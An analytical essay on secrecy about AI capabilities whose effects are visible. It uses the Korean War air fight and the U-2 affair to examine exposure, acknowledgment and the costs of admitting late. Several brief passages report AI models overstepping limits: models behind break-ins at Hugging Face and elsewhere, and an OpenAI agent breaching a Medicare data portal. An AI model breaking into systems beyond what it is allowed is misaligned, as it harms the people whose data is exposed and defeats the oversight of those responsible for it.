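# Secrecy about AI capabilities when visible effects give them away

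## Why actors keep secrets whose effects can be seen

AI laboratories and governments often keep quiet about what their AI systems can do, even when outsiders can see the effects of using them. A laboratory may train a model and use it internally without ever releasing it to the public. A government may use AI in military or intelligence work and decline to discuss it. Break-ins, software patches, mathematical proofs and air strikes then reveal some of these capabilities. Scholars of covert action know this problem from the Cold War, when states stayed silent about operations their rivals had already detected, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their work.

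In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a roughly 90-year-old question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof, a computer-checkable version, and a fairly detailed account of the search, in which on the order of 10,000 AI agents worked at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first launch. It gives very little information about the model behind the agents, beyond the fact that training began on August 28 and that the model was "significantly more capable" than the company's GPT‑6 Astra. In November Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported on the fears of staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and observed that the power of unreleased models was "already on public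 display", citing proofs like this one and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Any rival who reads the proof learns that such a model exists and roughly how strong it is, so it is less clear what OpenAI still protects by withholding details about the model.

### Effect, cause, actor and method

The word "secret" can refer to any of four things. The effect is the outcome, such as a proof, a breached server or a destroyed building. The cause is whatever produced the effect, such as an AI system working largely alone. The actor is the person, company or state responsible. The method is how the actor did it, which for an AI laboratory includes the model and its training. An effect is visible if outsiders can observe it, whether or not they know the cause.

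Outsiders can learn the effect, the actors, the cause and the method at different times, as OpenAI itself did that September when it was trying to find out about somebody else's work. By its own account, it heard on September 1 that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. This rumour described only an effect, and it was wrong. By September 6 OpenAI had connected it with two actors: Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. It learned the true effect only by talking to them. They had settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI knew something of the cause by September 8, when it said in a statement that the pair had used OpenAI's AI products. It says it saw the method only when the two released their work.

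Although false, the rumour was enough to start OpenAI working on all the open Millennium problems the same day. The company also cites a jump in its new model's performance, so the rumour does not explain the success. It does fit an observation in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote early in the Cold War. Wiener held that the most important single piece of information anyone could give away about atomic explosives was that they exist. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he wrote, is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. The percentage is rhetorical, but a scientist with that knowledge no longer has to wonder whether the attempt is worth making. The rumour had this effect on OpenAI even though nobody yet had the answer.

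In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) describes how the bombing of Hiroshima gave away the biggest secret, which was that such a weapon was possible and that the United States had built it. Much of the method for building it stayed secret, although the American government published a history of the project within days. In November 1945, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans ought to keep their practical production methods secret. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, helped by design information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Once an effect is visible, secrecy about the method mostly delays rivals, and in this case the delay was at most four years.

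### Covert, clandestine and open secrets

The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) collects the official US definitions of covert and clandestine activity. US law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, in which the government intends its role not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". Military doctrine uses "clandestine" for an operation whose sponsors try to conceal the operation itself. The effects of a covert action can therefore be visible to everyone as long as the sponsor stays hidden, while a clandestine operation is meant to go unnoticed. The same distinction applies to AI capabilities. A model that a laboratory trains and tells nobody about is a clandestine capability.

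Exposure occurs when an outsider links a visible effect to the hidden capability or to the actor behind it. Acknowledgment is the actor's official statement that the capability or action is its own. Either can happen without the other. A capability or action is an open secret when the relevant parties know about it but the responsible actor has not acknowledged it.

Alpöge's next result was neither secret nor officially disclosed, because the public learned the effect, the cause and the names from an employee while the company had not yet acknowledged them. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he had the proof late on the Sunday before, asked the chief executive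 about announcing it in the week of the company's stock market debut, and posted it on his own website the day after the debut. Anthropic did not answer a request for comment.

Laboratories usually acknowledge results of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic credited an earlier mathematical result to "an unreleased research version of Claude", and gave the number of sessions and the amount of text the model had produced. In a covert action, such as sabotaging a pipeline, a state hides its responsibility for a visible effect. A laboratory instead takes credit for the effect but withholds the model that produced it.

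### When denial convinces nobody

American covert action rested on plausible deniability. A 1948 National Security Council directive required planners to design operations so that the government, if caught, could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that this barely worked even in its supposed heyday. A book describing the CIA's operations in Europe was in print by 1953. American newspapers discussed the training of Cuban exiles in Florida and Guatemala before the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing. In the 1980s President Reagan hinted openly at American aid to the Afghan resistance, and senators toured the border. President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen.

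Cormac and Aldrich trace part of the confusion to the official definition. American officials did not distinguish between whether a government's role is apparent and whether the government acknowledges it. British officials did in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain was involved, and "deniable" if there was arguable evidence of official involvement but ministers could still, as a political matter, deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Ministers could issue such a denial without expecting informed people to believe it. Refusing to acknowledge an action that few informed observers doubt is called implausible deniability.

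Cormac and Aldrich think governments still run covert operations that get exposed because an unacknowledged act can threaten a target without forcing it to respond publicly. They draw on the political scientist Austin Carson's theory that rivals may both pretend an act is secret to avoid pressure to escalate. They write that when Israel struck a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, the warning to Iran depended on Israel's denials being implausible. Ambiguity also slows an alliance such as NATO, whose members have to agree on what happened before they can respond. Leaders can benefit at home too, because they can look tough without answering for the details. President Kennedy was astounded when his approval rating reached 82% after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

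The evidence for this argument is uneven. Many of the cases are paramilitary operations, which the two scholars themselves consider the least deniable, and they concede that their sample cannot include operations that are still hidden. Governments carried on after exposure, but this does not show that they had wanted it. A post on OUPblog restating the argument claims that they did ("Exposure is part of the plot") and applies this to the 2018 poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. According to the post, if Moscow ordered the attack, using a nerve agent traceable to Russia sent a message of strength. If Moscow did not, the stories about the attack still improved Vladimir Putin's strongman image. Because the post concludes that Russia's leadership looked strong whether or not it ordered the attack, the Skripal case cannot test the argument.

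Signalling also requires the target to see the act and understand it, which limits where the theory applies. British special forces' raids in Indonesia in the 1960s failed as signals, according to Cormac and Aldrich, because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor. IGCC's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* uses the term "unclaimed coercion" for imposing costs on an adversary without admitting to it, as in the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia. This too works only if the victim can guess who did it. A laboratory that hides a model is not usually threatening anyone, so its silence needs another explanation, such as protecting the method or avoiding alarm. The distinction between exposure and acknowledgment still applies to laboratories, as does the finding that an actor can tolerate exposure for years while acknowledging nothing.

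### The price of a late admission

Some actors eventually acknowledge what they kept secret, and doing so late harms them. This harm is different from the better-known "audience costs", the support a leader loses by retreating from a public stand. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. Audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on. Because retreat becomes more damaging, an adversary can learn from a leader's persistence whether that leader would really fight. Political scientists have since disputed how often leaders suffer such costs in practice.

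A late admission differs from the case Fearon described because the actor has not backed down from a public threat. The audience punishes concealment or an earlier lie, and it may include victims, customers or regulators as well as voters. The punishment probably grows with the length of the silence, and it does not show a rival how resolved the actor is. It may also prolong the secrecy, since an actor that has waited six months faces a harsher punishment for admitting than it did after one month, and so has more reason to keep waiting. Calling this an audience cost extends Fearon's concept, and evidence for the original does not automatically support the extension.

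An outright denial is a public commitment, so a government that denies an operation and later admits it has gone back on its word. Saying "no comment" avoids that risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which guarded nuclear secrets after the Second World War, made "no comment" its standard policy for a different reason. Physicists with no connection to the weapons programme were publishing articles with titles like "How to Make an Atom Bomb". Shapin explains that censoring these articles would have confirmed that they contained real secrets, while approving them would have seemed to confirm that their contents were correct.

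### The odds of exposure

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory hides a capability with visible effects and that each month there is a 10% chance of exposure. The probability that the secret survives six months is 0.9^6, or about 0.53. The chance of exposure is therefore about 47% within six months and 72% within a year.

Visible effects raise the monthly chance of exposure, because each one gives outsiders something to explain. Joseph and Malis (2026) point out in *Cover Stories* that even without direct evidence, people who see a change they knew a government wanted draw inferences about what it has done. People can reason the same way about AI capabilities, since few organisations could have produced a proof of a famous conjecture. If visible effects doubled the monthly chance in the example to 20%, the six-month chance would rise to 74%. But Joseph and Malis also find that a government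 has an incentive to act openly as well as secretly, because the open action can seem to account for the change and make the secret one easier to deny.

Exposing one secret can reveal others, which the simple calculation ignores. de Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, recounts how investigators found that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had issued its operatives consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade, so identifying one officer could lead to others. If two secrets each have the invented 10% monthly chance of exposure and are independent, the chance that both come out within six months is 22%. If exposing either one reveals the other, the chance is 72%. An inquiry into one incident can also expose others, as when OpenAI (2026) reviewed a break-in by its own models and found further cases.

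Nobody knows the chance that a real secret will come out in a given month. Historians can study only the secrets that came out, so any rate they estimated from those would probably be too high.

### Four questions for every case

Secrets with visible effects differ a good deal in what keeps them going and in what they cost. Four questions bring out the differences.

1. What could outsiders see? A published proof shows the whole result. A software patch may show only that somebody found a flaw, and leave open who found it and how.

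2. Who already knew? A secret kept from the public may be no secret to a rival. When President Truman told Stalin at Potsdam about a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably, Shapin writes, because Fuchs had already informed the Soviets. Truman himself had learned of the bomb only on taking office three months earlier.

3. What would acknowledgment change? It might force a rival to respond, or break a promise to a partner. Cormac and Aldrich describe how unnamed US officials fed the press stories about CIA drones in Yemen while the government never formally acknowledged Yemen's part, and so technically kept its pledge of secrecy. Silence also leaves room for rumour. During the insurgency in Iraq many people believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment.

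4. Who was harmed by waiting? Alpöge's delay of a few days left nobody obviously worse off, whereas the users of flawed software stay at risk until someone tells them or fixes it. The harm can also fall on the side that keeps the secret. Wiener recalled an equation that arose in three separate American military projects during the Second World War. Secrecy kept each project from learning of the others' work, so the equation had to be solved three times, at a cost of six months to a year and probably more.

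## Soviet pilots in the Korean War: an open secret kept by both sides

From November 1950 until the armistice in July 1953, Soviet fighter pilots fought American airmen over North Korea. Moscow disguised the pilots, American intelligence identified them within five months, and neither government told the public. Austin Carson uses the air war as a central case in his theory of why enemies sometimes keep each other's secrets.

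### How Soviet pilots entered the war

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By October, an American-led United Nations force had driven the invaders back and was advancing towards the Chinese border. China was preparing to send troops but had almost no air force to protect them. Stalin had promised Mao Zedong that the Soviet Union would handle the air war, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), he had changed his mind by October 10 because he feared giving the United States a pretext for a nuclear attack. He offered China more jets and limited air support instead. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed for American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, thinks he had to offer at least this much because Chinese troops had to cross the Yalu River by bridge and somebody had to defend the bridges.

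On November 1, 1950, swept-wing jets surprised UN pilots over the Yalu. Xiaoming Zhang's book *Red Wings Over the Yalu* identifies the jets' pilots as Russian. A 2003 Washington Times review of the book noted that the US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that they were Chinese.

The commander of the Soviet fighters summarized their war in *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Their first task was to protect the Yalu bridges, nearby airfields and a hydroelectric station. The corps could field about 60 combat-ready crews until the middle of 1951, and 120 to 150 after that. Its yearly totals add up to more than 60,000 sorties. The commander claimed 1,097 enemy aircraft shot down, against a loss of 110 Soviet pilots and 319 aircraft. That claim is almost certainly inflated, since the US Air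 Force acknowledged only 139 losses in air combat, but the sortie count alone shows that the corps was far more than a token force. An estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel took part, many of them on anti-aircraft guns.

Moscow tried to hide its pilots' involvement. Their MiG-15s carried North Korean markings and they wore North Korean uniforms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, although Weathersby describes both as Chinese. They had orders to speak Korean on the radio, but few knew any, so they flew with a small tablet of common Korean messages spelled out in Cyrillic. They also had orders to stay away from the Yellow Sea and from territory held by UN forces, where the Americans might capture a pilot who bailed out. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh came down in UN-controlled territory and shot himself to avoid capture.

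Soviet pilots abandoned the language rule in real dogfights, and in the later years their jets often flew with Soviet insignia. But the limits on where they could fly stayed in force throughout the war. Soviet commanders may have soon stopped worrying about what American airmen knew, while still fearing that a pilot would be captured alive and Washington would present him to the press.

### What American intelligence heard

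American reconnaissance crews spotted 122 MiGs arriving in northeastern China in August 1950, according to *Spying on the MiGs* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the sighting did not show who would fly them. American codebreakers could not find out by reading Soviet messages either. The Soviet cipher systems they had broken all "went dark" in 1948, after a Soviet agent inside the American codebreaking service revealed how successful it had been, according to *The Korean War*, an official National Security Agency history (Hatch and Benson, 2000). For much of the war, the Americans relied on uncoded messages and on the patterns of radio traffic.

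Uncoded radio speech gave the pilots away. On March 29, 1951, the US Air Force Security Service reported hearing urgent exchanges in "excellent Russian" between aircraft and ground controllers. The CIA (1951) called this the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots in the war and predicted that Moscow would probably limit itself to protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines. "We were fighting our own little war with the Soviets," one of the listeners later recalled in a history that appears in RallyPoint's *Korean War*.

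In March 1952 the CIA (1952) reported the Air Force's belief that Soviet officers probably commanded the enemy's whole air effort from a joint headquarters at Mukden, in Manchuria. In July the CIA (1952) reported that Soviet pilots had flown at least 75% of the MiG-15s in combat from March to May and Chinese pilots 10%, while analysts could not identify the remaining 15%. Chinese pilots had flown so little that they were going up only as a show of force. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, quotes American intelligence agencies' conclusion that a "de facto air war" was under way between the UN and the Soviet Union.

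The US government did not tell the public any of this. It did not disclose that US Navy fighters had fought MiGs coming from the direction of Vladivostok in November 1952. In January 1953 officials rejected a plan to direct Russian-language leaflets and broadcasts at enemy forces, because people might infer that Americans were fighting Soviet troops. When released prisoners came home that spring and described Soviet airmen in uniform, the government classified their accounts. Soviet veterans began to talk openly in 1989, and the release stamps on the CIA's bulletins date from 2010.

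### Carson's theory

Carson set out his explanation in an article on Korea, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and extended it in *Secret Wars* (2018) to conflicts from the Spanish Civil War to the American occupation of Iraq. He starts from the difference between what rivals know and what they acknowledge to their publics. Borrowing from the sociologist Erving Goffman, he compares a limited war to a play in which the public sees only the stage, while the rival governments can also see backstage. Major powers almost always detect each other's covert interventions, so the secrecy is mainly aimed at the public.

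On this account, publicity is dangerous because it strengthens hawks. If Truman had announced in March 1951 that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, newspapers and members of Congress might well have demanded attacks on the air bases in Manchuria, or on the Soviet Union itself. If he had then held back, he would have looked weak, and Stalin, publicly accused, would have had his own reputation to defend. As long as neither man acknowledged the fighting, both could hold back without anyone seeing them do it. Weathersby similarly says that Truman went along with the fiction of Chinese pilots to prevent a domestic outcry for war with the Soviet Union.

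By staying silent, each rival also signals that it wants to keep the fighting limited, and the signal is believable because silence requires sacrifices. According to Shulsky (2019), in a review also titled *Secret Wars*, an intervener that hides its role may have to send a smaller force with fewer weapons, has more awkward supply lines, and gets no public credit for standing by an ally. A government that detects the intervention and says nothing gives up a chance to embarrass its enemy. A government that wanted a general war would have little reason to make these sacrifices, so each side can infer that the other wants a limited one. In March 1951, the CIA's analysts did forecast a limited Soviet role, but their bulletin does not mention the pilots' disguise, so it cannot show that they read the disguise as a signal.

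Carson calls the result tacit collusion, since the two sides need never discuss it. It can continue even after journalists have exposed an intervention. Implausible denials are still useful then, because a government that refuses to acknowledge the obvious shows that it does not want a public confrontation. Carson concedes that wide coverage weakens this effect.

A detector will not always stay quiet. Carson expects collusion when the danger of escalation is acute and when other parties that know the secret are keeping it too. A small model, which is an illustration and not Carson's own, shows how the two conditions combine. Let G be what the detector gains by publishing, D the damage it expects from the escalation that publicity could set off, and q the chance that somebody else will publish anyway. Publishing is worth G − D. Silence is worth −qD, because the damage then comes only if somebody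 else talks. Silence is the better choice when

(1 − q)D > G.

If D is five times G, the detector should keep quiet as long as the chance that someone else will publish is below 80%. Above that, it may as well publish and collect the gain. If the detector sees little risk of escalation, D is small, and the detector should publish regardless of what the others do.

### Objections from other scholars

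In a review published in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), the political scientist John Schuessler notes that Carson's theory correctly accounts for both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of the 16 interventions Carson examined. That is a good score, but it does not show that secrecy kept those wars small. Carson restricts the theory to local conflicts that have not already escalated to a large scale, so wars in which secrecy failed early may never be counted. His definition of large-scale escalation also includes "publicly acknowledged" combat between major powers, so an announcement about the Soviet pilots would itself have been an escalation, even if nobody had fired another shot. A fairer test would be whether publicity leads to new targets or bigger forces.

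Schuessler's main complaint is that the theory needs a large war to be so terrible that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they all worry about it. He asks why hawks would have much influence, or why rivals would find it so hard to communicate, if everybody dreads the same outcome. He suspects that moderate stakes explain much of the secrecy in Korea. Both superpowers could accept losing that war, so they could fight it quietly. He would not expect the same behaviour in a war over Taiwan. Carson answers that leaders fear stumbling into a war that nobody chose, which can happen even when all of them dread it. This is a reasonable answer about the danger, but it does not address Schuessler's point about stakes, which narrows the range of cases to which the theory applies.

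Jessica Weeks doubts that an elected leader would find silence as attractive as Carson supposes. Voters who cannot see a response may conclude there is none. If the secret leaks, they may also punish the leader for going around democratic checks, even if they would have supported the policy. In the model above, this makes silence less attractive whenever somebody else might publish. The objection is weaker for Korea than elsewhere, because Truman was already fighting a large and very public war, so nobody could accuse him of doing nothing. Weeks herself observes that democracies in Carson's cases usually paired a covert intervention with an open one.

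She also questions whether danger is what leads to secrecy. Leaders partly choose how dangerous an intervention will be, and dictators may be both readier to take risks and better at keeping secrets, so the type of government could explain the link between danger and secrecy. Carson replies that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all used covert intervention, and that the danger also depends on what opponents and third parties do. The variety of leaders is evidence against regime type as the whole explanation, but regime type could still be part of it.

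Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, raises a different difficulty. He argues that China wanted to drive American forces off the Korean peninsula and could do so only with a huge army, which it could not hide. It sent the army anyway, calling the soldiers "volunteers", and risked direct American attacks on its territory. The Soviet Union could use a smaller, disguised force because its task was to guard bridges and airfields from behind friendly lines. Fear of escalation can therefore make secrecy attractive only when the mission can be carried out secretly, and Carson largely accepts this.

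### Legal and domestic explanations

Michael Poznansky's *Feigning Compliance* (2019) argues that states hide interventions to avoid openly breaching international law. Winter-Levy adds, citing the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, that an act a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of state practice, which is one of the bases of customary international law. An unacknowledged breach therefore does less to change the rules for other states.

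Poznansky's argument may help explain why Stalin disguised the Soviet pilots, but it doesn't explain why Truman protected the disguise. The UN had called on its members to help repel North Korea's attack, so open Soviet combat against UN aircraft would have been hard to defend legally. But the United States was fighting under the same call, so it could have exposed the pilots and put Moscow in the wrong without weakening its own legal position.

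The older explanation is that leaders use secrecy to escape accountability at home, by hiding wars that their voters would oppose. Americans knew they were fighting in Korea, but Truman may have been hiding how dangerous the war had become. Shulsky points out that news of an adversary's intervention can frighten a dovish public and turn it against its own government's involvement. A government that complains about an intervention and then does little also reveals its weakness. Either motive would have produced the same silence as the one Carson proposes, which concerns voters who want more war rather than less.

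Washington may also have kept quiet to protect its interception of Soviet radio. Soviet units switched to a different radio band in 1951–52, and the Air Force Security Service had to scramble to hear them again. Publishing the intercepts could have prompted more such changes.

Silence looks the same from outside whatever the reason for it, so only internal papers can separate these explanations.

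| Explanation | Who must not find out | Papers that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation control | People who would demand retaliation | Officials arguing that publicity would force them to bomb Manchuria or Soviet territory |
| International law | Other governments and the UN | Legal advice against open action, and open action wherever the lawyers approved |
| Domestic accountability | Voters and legislators who would oppose the fighting | Memos about elections, war-weariness or keeping Congress uninformed |
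| Protecting intelligence | The rival | Warnings about losing intercepts, and publication once other evidence was available |

Protecting radio interception cannot fully explain Washington's secrecy, because the government also classified the prisoners' accounts, which would have revealed nothing about interception. The decision against Russian-language leaflets shows that officials worried about what people would infer, but not whether they feared demands to escalate the war or to scale it back. Winter-Levy praises the candid records Carson found of American policymakers foreseeing and then tracking casualties from covert Soviet and Chinese forces. Those records establish what Washington knew, but the best evidence of why it kept quiet would be minutes in which Truman's advisers considered an announcement and gave their reasons for rejecting it.

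Escalation control is the best single explanation for the secrecy during the war, because it applies to both governments and is consistent with the limits that Soviet commanders kept after the disguise had failed. It explains much less well why an official American history still pointed to Chinese pilots in 1983, thirty years after the armistice. Habit, classification rules or embarrassment seem more likely reasons by then.

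### What the theory needs before it applies to AI

In Korea only a few governments could prove who was flying the MiGs. The more parties that can expose a secret, the less any one of them gains by keeping it. In the earlier example, D is five times G. If every other detector independently has a 90% chance of staying quiet, the chance that they all do is about 21% with 15 others, which makes silence slightly better than publishing, but about 19% with 16, which makes publishing better. Real detectors watch each other, so collusion would probably break down sooner. Winter-Levy describes how many detectors there now are, from private intelligence firms to amateur researchers using commercial satellite images. Two governments might stay silent about a capability that only they can detect, as in Korea. But independent researchers, customers and rival laboratories can all notice the effects of an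 AI system, and some of them build their reputations by publishing.

The parties also need to share an interest in restraint. Stalin and Truman both feared a world war, and each had reason to think the other did. Two governments that caught each other using AI in military operations might be in a similar position. Two laboratories competing for customers usually are not, because exposing a rival's hidden model is unlikely to lead to an outcome they both fear. The same goes for a private company that discovers a foreign government misusing its product, since it may gain credit for disclosing the misuse and has no forces that could escalate a conflict.

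Finally, the public must be unable to see the effect clearly, or at least unable to tell who caused it. Americans knew aircraft were being lost over Korea, but the people who could recognise a Russian in the cockpit were mostly airmen, radio operators and prisoners, and the government could classify what they reported. An AI-assisted intrusion can stay hidden in the same way if the victim and the attacker both keep quiet. Silence cannot hide a published proof or a failure that shuts down a service people use every day. It can at most conceal the cause, the actor or the method.

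## The U-2 incident of 1960: the cost of admitting late

The Soviet and American governments kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea throughout the war. Seven years after the armistice, Moscow chose to publicise an American secret. The CIA's U-2 spy planes had been flying over Soviet territory since 1956, and Moscow had known about the flights almost from the start. When a Soviet missile brought one down on May 1, 1960, the American government released a false story. Premier Nikita Khrushchev disproved it on May 7, and a summit in Paris collapsed nine days later.

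### Flights that Moscow could see

The U-2 flew at about 70,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could reach. President Eisenhower approved flights over the Soviet Union in June 1956, partly because the CIA had assured him that the Soviets would not notice them or would get only vague indications. According to a declassified internal CIA history (1992), this assurance soon proved wrong. East European radars picked up the first mission, over Poland and East Germany on June 20, although the operators misread its altitude as 42,000 feet. Flights on July 4 and 5 reached Leningrad and Moscow. Analysts later found MiG fighters in the July photographs, climbing towards the U-2s and falling away. According to a declassified record on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, Soviet air defence tracked the July 10 flight with only two short interruptions, and one of its altitude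 readings was accurate to within 100 feet.

Moscow protested that same day, in a note that gave the routes of the first two flights but misidentified the aircraft as a twin-engine US Air Force bomber. Washington replied that no American "military planes" had been there, which was literally true, because the U-2s belonged to the CIA. The State Department published both notes in its Bulletin that month. Eisenhower suspended the flights, saying that Soviet protests were one thing, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another".

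Eisenhower later allowed a few more flights. A U-2 crossed the Soviet Far East on March 1, 1958, carrying devices meant to hide it from radar. Soviet radar tracked it anyway, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington protested four days later. Eisenhower then stopped flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months.

On April 9, 1960, Soviet radar tracked another U-2, and this time Moscow did not protest. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said that this was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie". Khrushchev told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that Moscow had stopped protesting because Washington had blandly denied knowing anything about an earlier flight. Thompson's telegram appears in *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60*, part of the U.S. Department of State's official record of American foreign policy. If Khrushchev was telling the truth, the earlier denial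 led Moscow to withhold a protest that would have warned Washington, and American officials then mistook the silence for tolerance.

The secrecy also did some harm at home. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new heavy bombers, but the U-2 photographs from July 1956 showed none at any of the nine bases covered. Eisenhower used this evidence to refuse requests for more American bombers. He could not tell Congress where it came from, although Soviet radar operators knew more about the flights than most senators did. Some members of Congress suspected that officials had manipulated the figures for budgetary reasons. Because of the same secrecy, the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, faced sharp questions in the Senate about Soviet missiles in January 1960.

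### From a weather plane to an admission

Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev and the leaders of Britain and France in Paris on May 16. He had told advisers in February that his great asset at a summit was his reputation for honesty, and that the Soviets could ruin it by displaying a captured U-2. He still authorised one more flight, provided it took place by May 1. Bad weather delayed it until that day, a Soviet holiday. Soviet radar found the plane before it crossed the border, and there was so little other air traffic that it was easy to follow. Four and a half hours into the flight, a missile exploded behind it near Sverdlovsk, and the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, came down by parachute.

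CIA officials assumed that nobody could survive a crash from such a height, so they used a cover story that Eisenhower had approved in 1956, that U-2s were doing weather research for the civilian agency that later became NASA. The CIA's historians call this overconfident. Pilots had survived bailing out at extreme altitudes, crashed U-2s had come down in fairly good condition, and the explosive charge on board was only big enough to wreck the camera.

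| Date in May 1960 | Moscow | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Says nothing | NASA reports a weather plane missing in Turkey after its pilot had oxygen trouble |
| 5 | Khrushchev announces the downing of a spy plane and does not mention the pilot | The State Department and NASA repeat the weather story |
| 7 | Khrushchev reveals that Powers is alive and displays film from the plane | The State Department admits a probable spy flight but says nobody in Washington authorised it |
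| 9 | Khrushchev asks publicly what sort of government would allow such a flight without permission | Secretary of State Christian Herter says that Eisenhower ordered intelligence gathering but did not authorise specific missions |
| 11 | Soviet officials display the wreckage | Eisenhower takes responsibility |
| 16 | Khrushchev demands that Eisenhower condemn the flights, renounce them and punish those responsible | Eisenhower says the flights have stopped and refuses to apologise |

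Khrushchev deliberately released his evidence a little at a time. He later wrote that as long as the Americans thought the pilot was dead, they would go on saying that the plane had strayed. They had one chance to stop, on the afternoon of May 5, when Thompson's "most urgent" cable reached Washington, reporting that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had spoken of questioning the pilot. Officials had already agreed that morning to stand by the weather story, and they kept to it.

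The admission was incomplete. Herter's claim about specific missions was misleading, because Eisenhower had personally approved "one additional operation" six days before the plane was lost, though he left the choice of route to the CIA. On May 24 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that officials testifying to Congress should not give the impression that he had approved particular flights.

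### What changed between April and May

Moscow learned little in May about whether American planes were crossing its territory. Eisenhower told Republican senators on May 11 that Khrushchev knew too much to believe this had been the first flight, according to a memorandum held by his presidential library and described by the Eisenhower Foundation. The April 9 flight had caused no diplomatic trouble. By May 7, however, Khrushchev could show the world a pilot and wreckage that disproved the story Washington had publicly committed itself to. In Carson's terms, the two rivals could no longer hold back without others noticing.

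Eisenhower could have disavowed the flight even after it was exposed. Khrushchev had made this easier by suggesting that the president might not have known about it. Thompson advised Eisenhower to deny personal knowledge if possible, and Dulles offered to take the blame and resign. Eisenhower refused because he did not want to seem to have lost control of his government. Two weeks later, Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told him that disavowing the flight would probably have been wiser.

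A disavowal might not have saved the summit. Khrushchev wanted concessions over Berlin and had reason to doubt that he would get any. As early as May 7, Thompson suspected that Khrushchev was using the plane to prepare Soviet opinion for a crisis. Robert Amory of the CIA passed on a similar theory to the National Security Council, that Khrushchev expected the summit to fail and wanted the United States to take the blame. Still, Khrushchev would have found it harder to meet with a president who had just claimed the flights as his own policy than with one who blamed a subordinate.

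### The act, the lie and the delay

A government that admits something late can suffer for what it did, for lying about it and for the delay. The U-2 affair shows the first two fairly clearly.

All three of Khrushchev's demands in Paris concerned the flights, and none mentioned the weather story. The diplomatic damage therefore came mostly from the flights themselves, once they had become public and Eisenhower had taken responsibility for them. America's allies also reacted to the flights. Norway and Pakistan, whose airfields were at the two ends of Powers's route, sent protests that Herter described as going through the motions. In July, Japan asked the United States to remove its U-2s from the country.

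The lie mostly hurt those who told it. NASA, worried about its reputation and prospects for international cooperation, withdrew from the cover story that summer. Democrats and Republicans fought over the administration's handling of the affair, according to *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*, a Congressional Quarterly account. Eisenhower called the first statement a blunder. He also joked to congressional leaders that they could punish him only by impeachment, and the Speaker of the House replied that Eisenhower didn't have enough time left in office for that. The political damage might have been greater for a president who could run again.

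The harm from delay is much harder to see here. Eisenhower regretted speaking too soon, telling the same leaders that, on reflection, it would have been a good idea "to count to ten". A few more days of silence would probably have hurt him less than the weather story did. Delay does more harm when someone needs the information to protect themselves, as Australia's government arguably did in 2026, when it waited from June to September to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal.

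One way to separate the costs is to compare a leader's approval rating in four situations:

- A₀: there was no flight
- A₁: the leader admits the flight at once
- A₂: the leader says nothing for ten days and then admits it
- A₃: the leader denies it and admits it after ten days

The act lowers the rating by A₀ − A₁, the delay by A₁ − A₂, and the lie by A₂ − A₃. With invented ratings of 60%, 55%, 52% and 43%, the act would lower the rating by 5 points, the delay by 3 and the lie by 9. Historians of the U-2 can observe only A₃, so they can argue about the three effects but cannot measure them separately. An experimenter could do so by randomly assigning people to read one of the four versions. A fuller design would also vary the length of the delay.

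### What the experiments measure

Political scientists have run many experiments like this, but mostly about threats. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test how people judge a leader who threatens a foreign country and then backs down. He found that people punish such leaders across a wide range of conditions, and more severely after greater escalation. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* also found a penalty in an experiment on 2,235 people, though its size varied.

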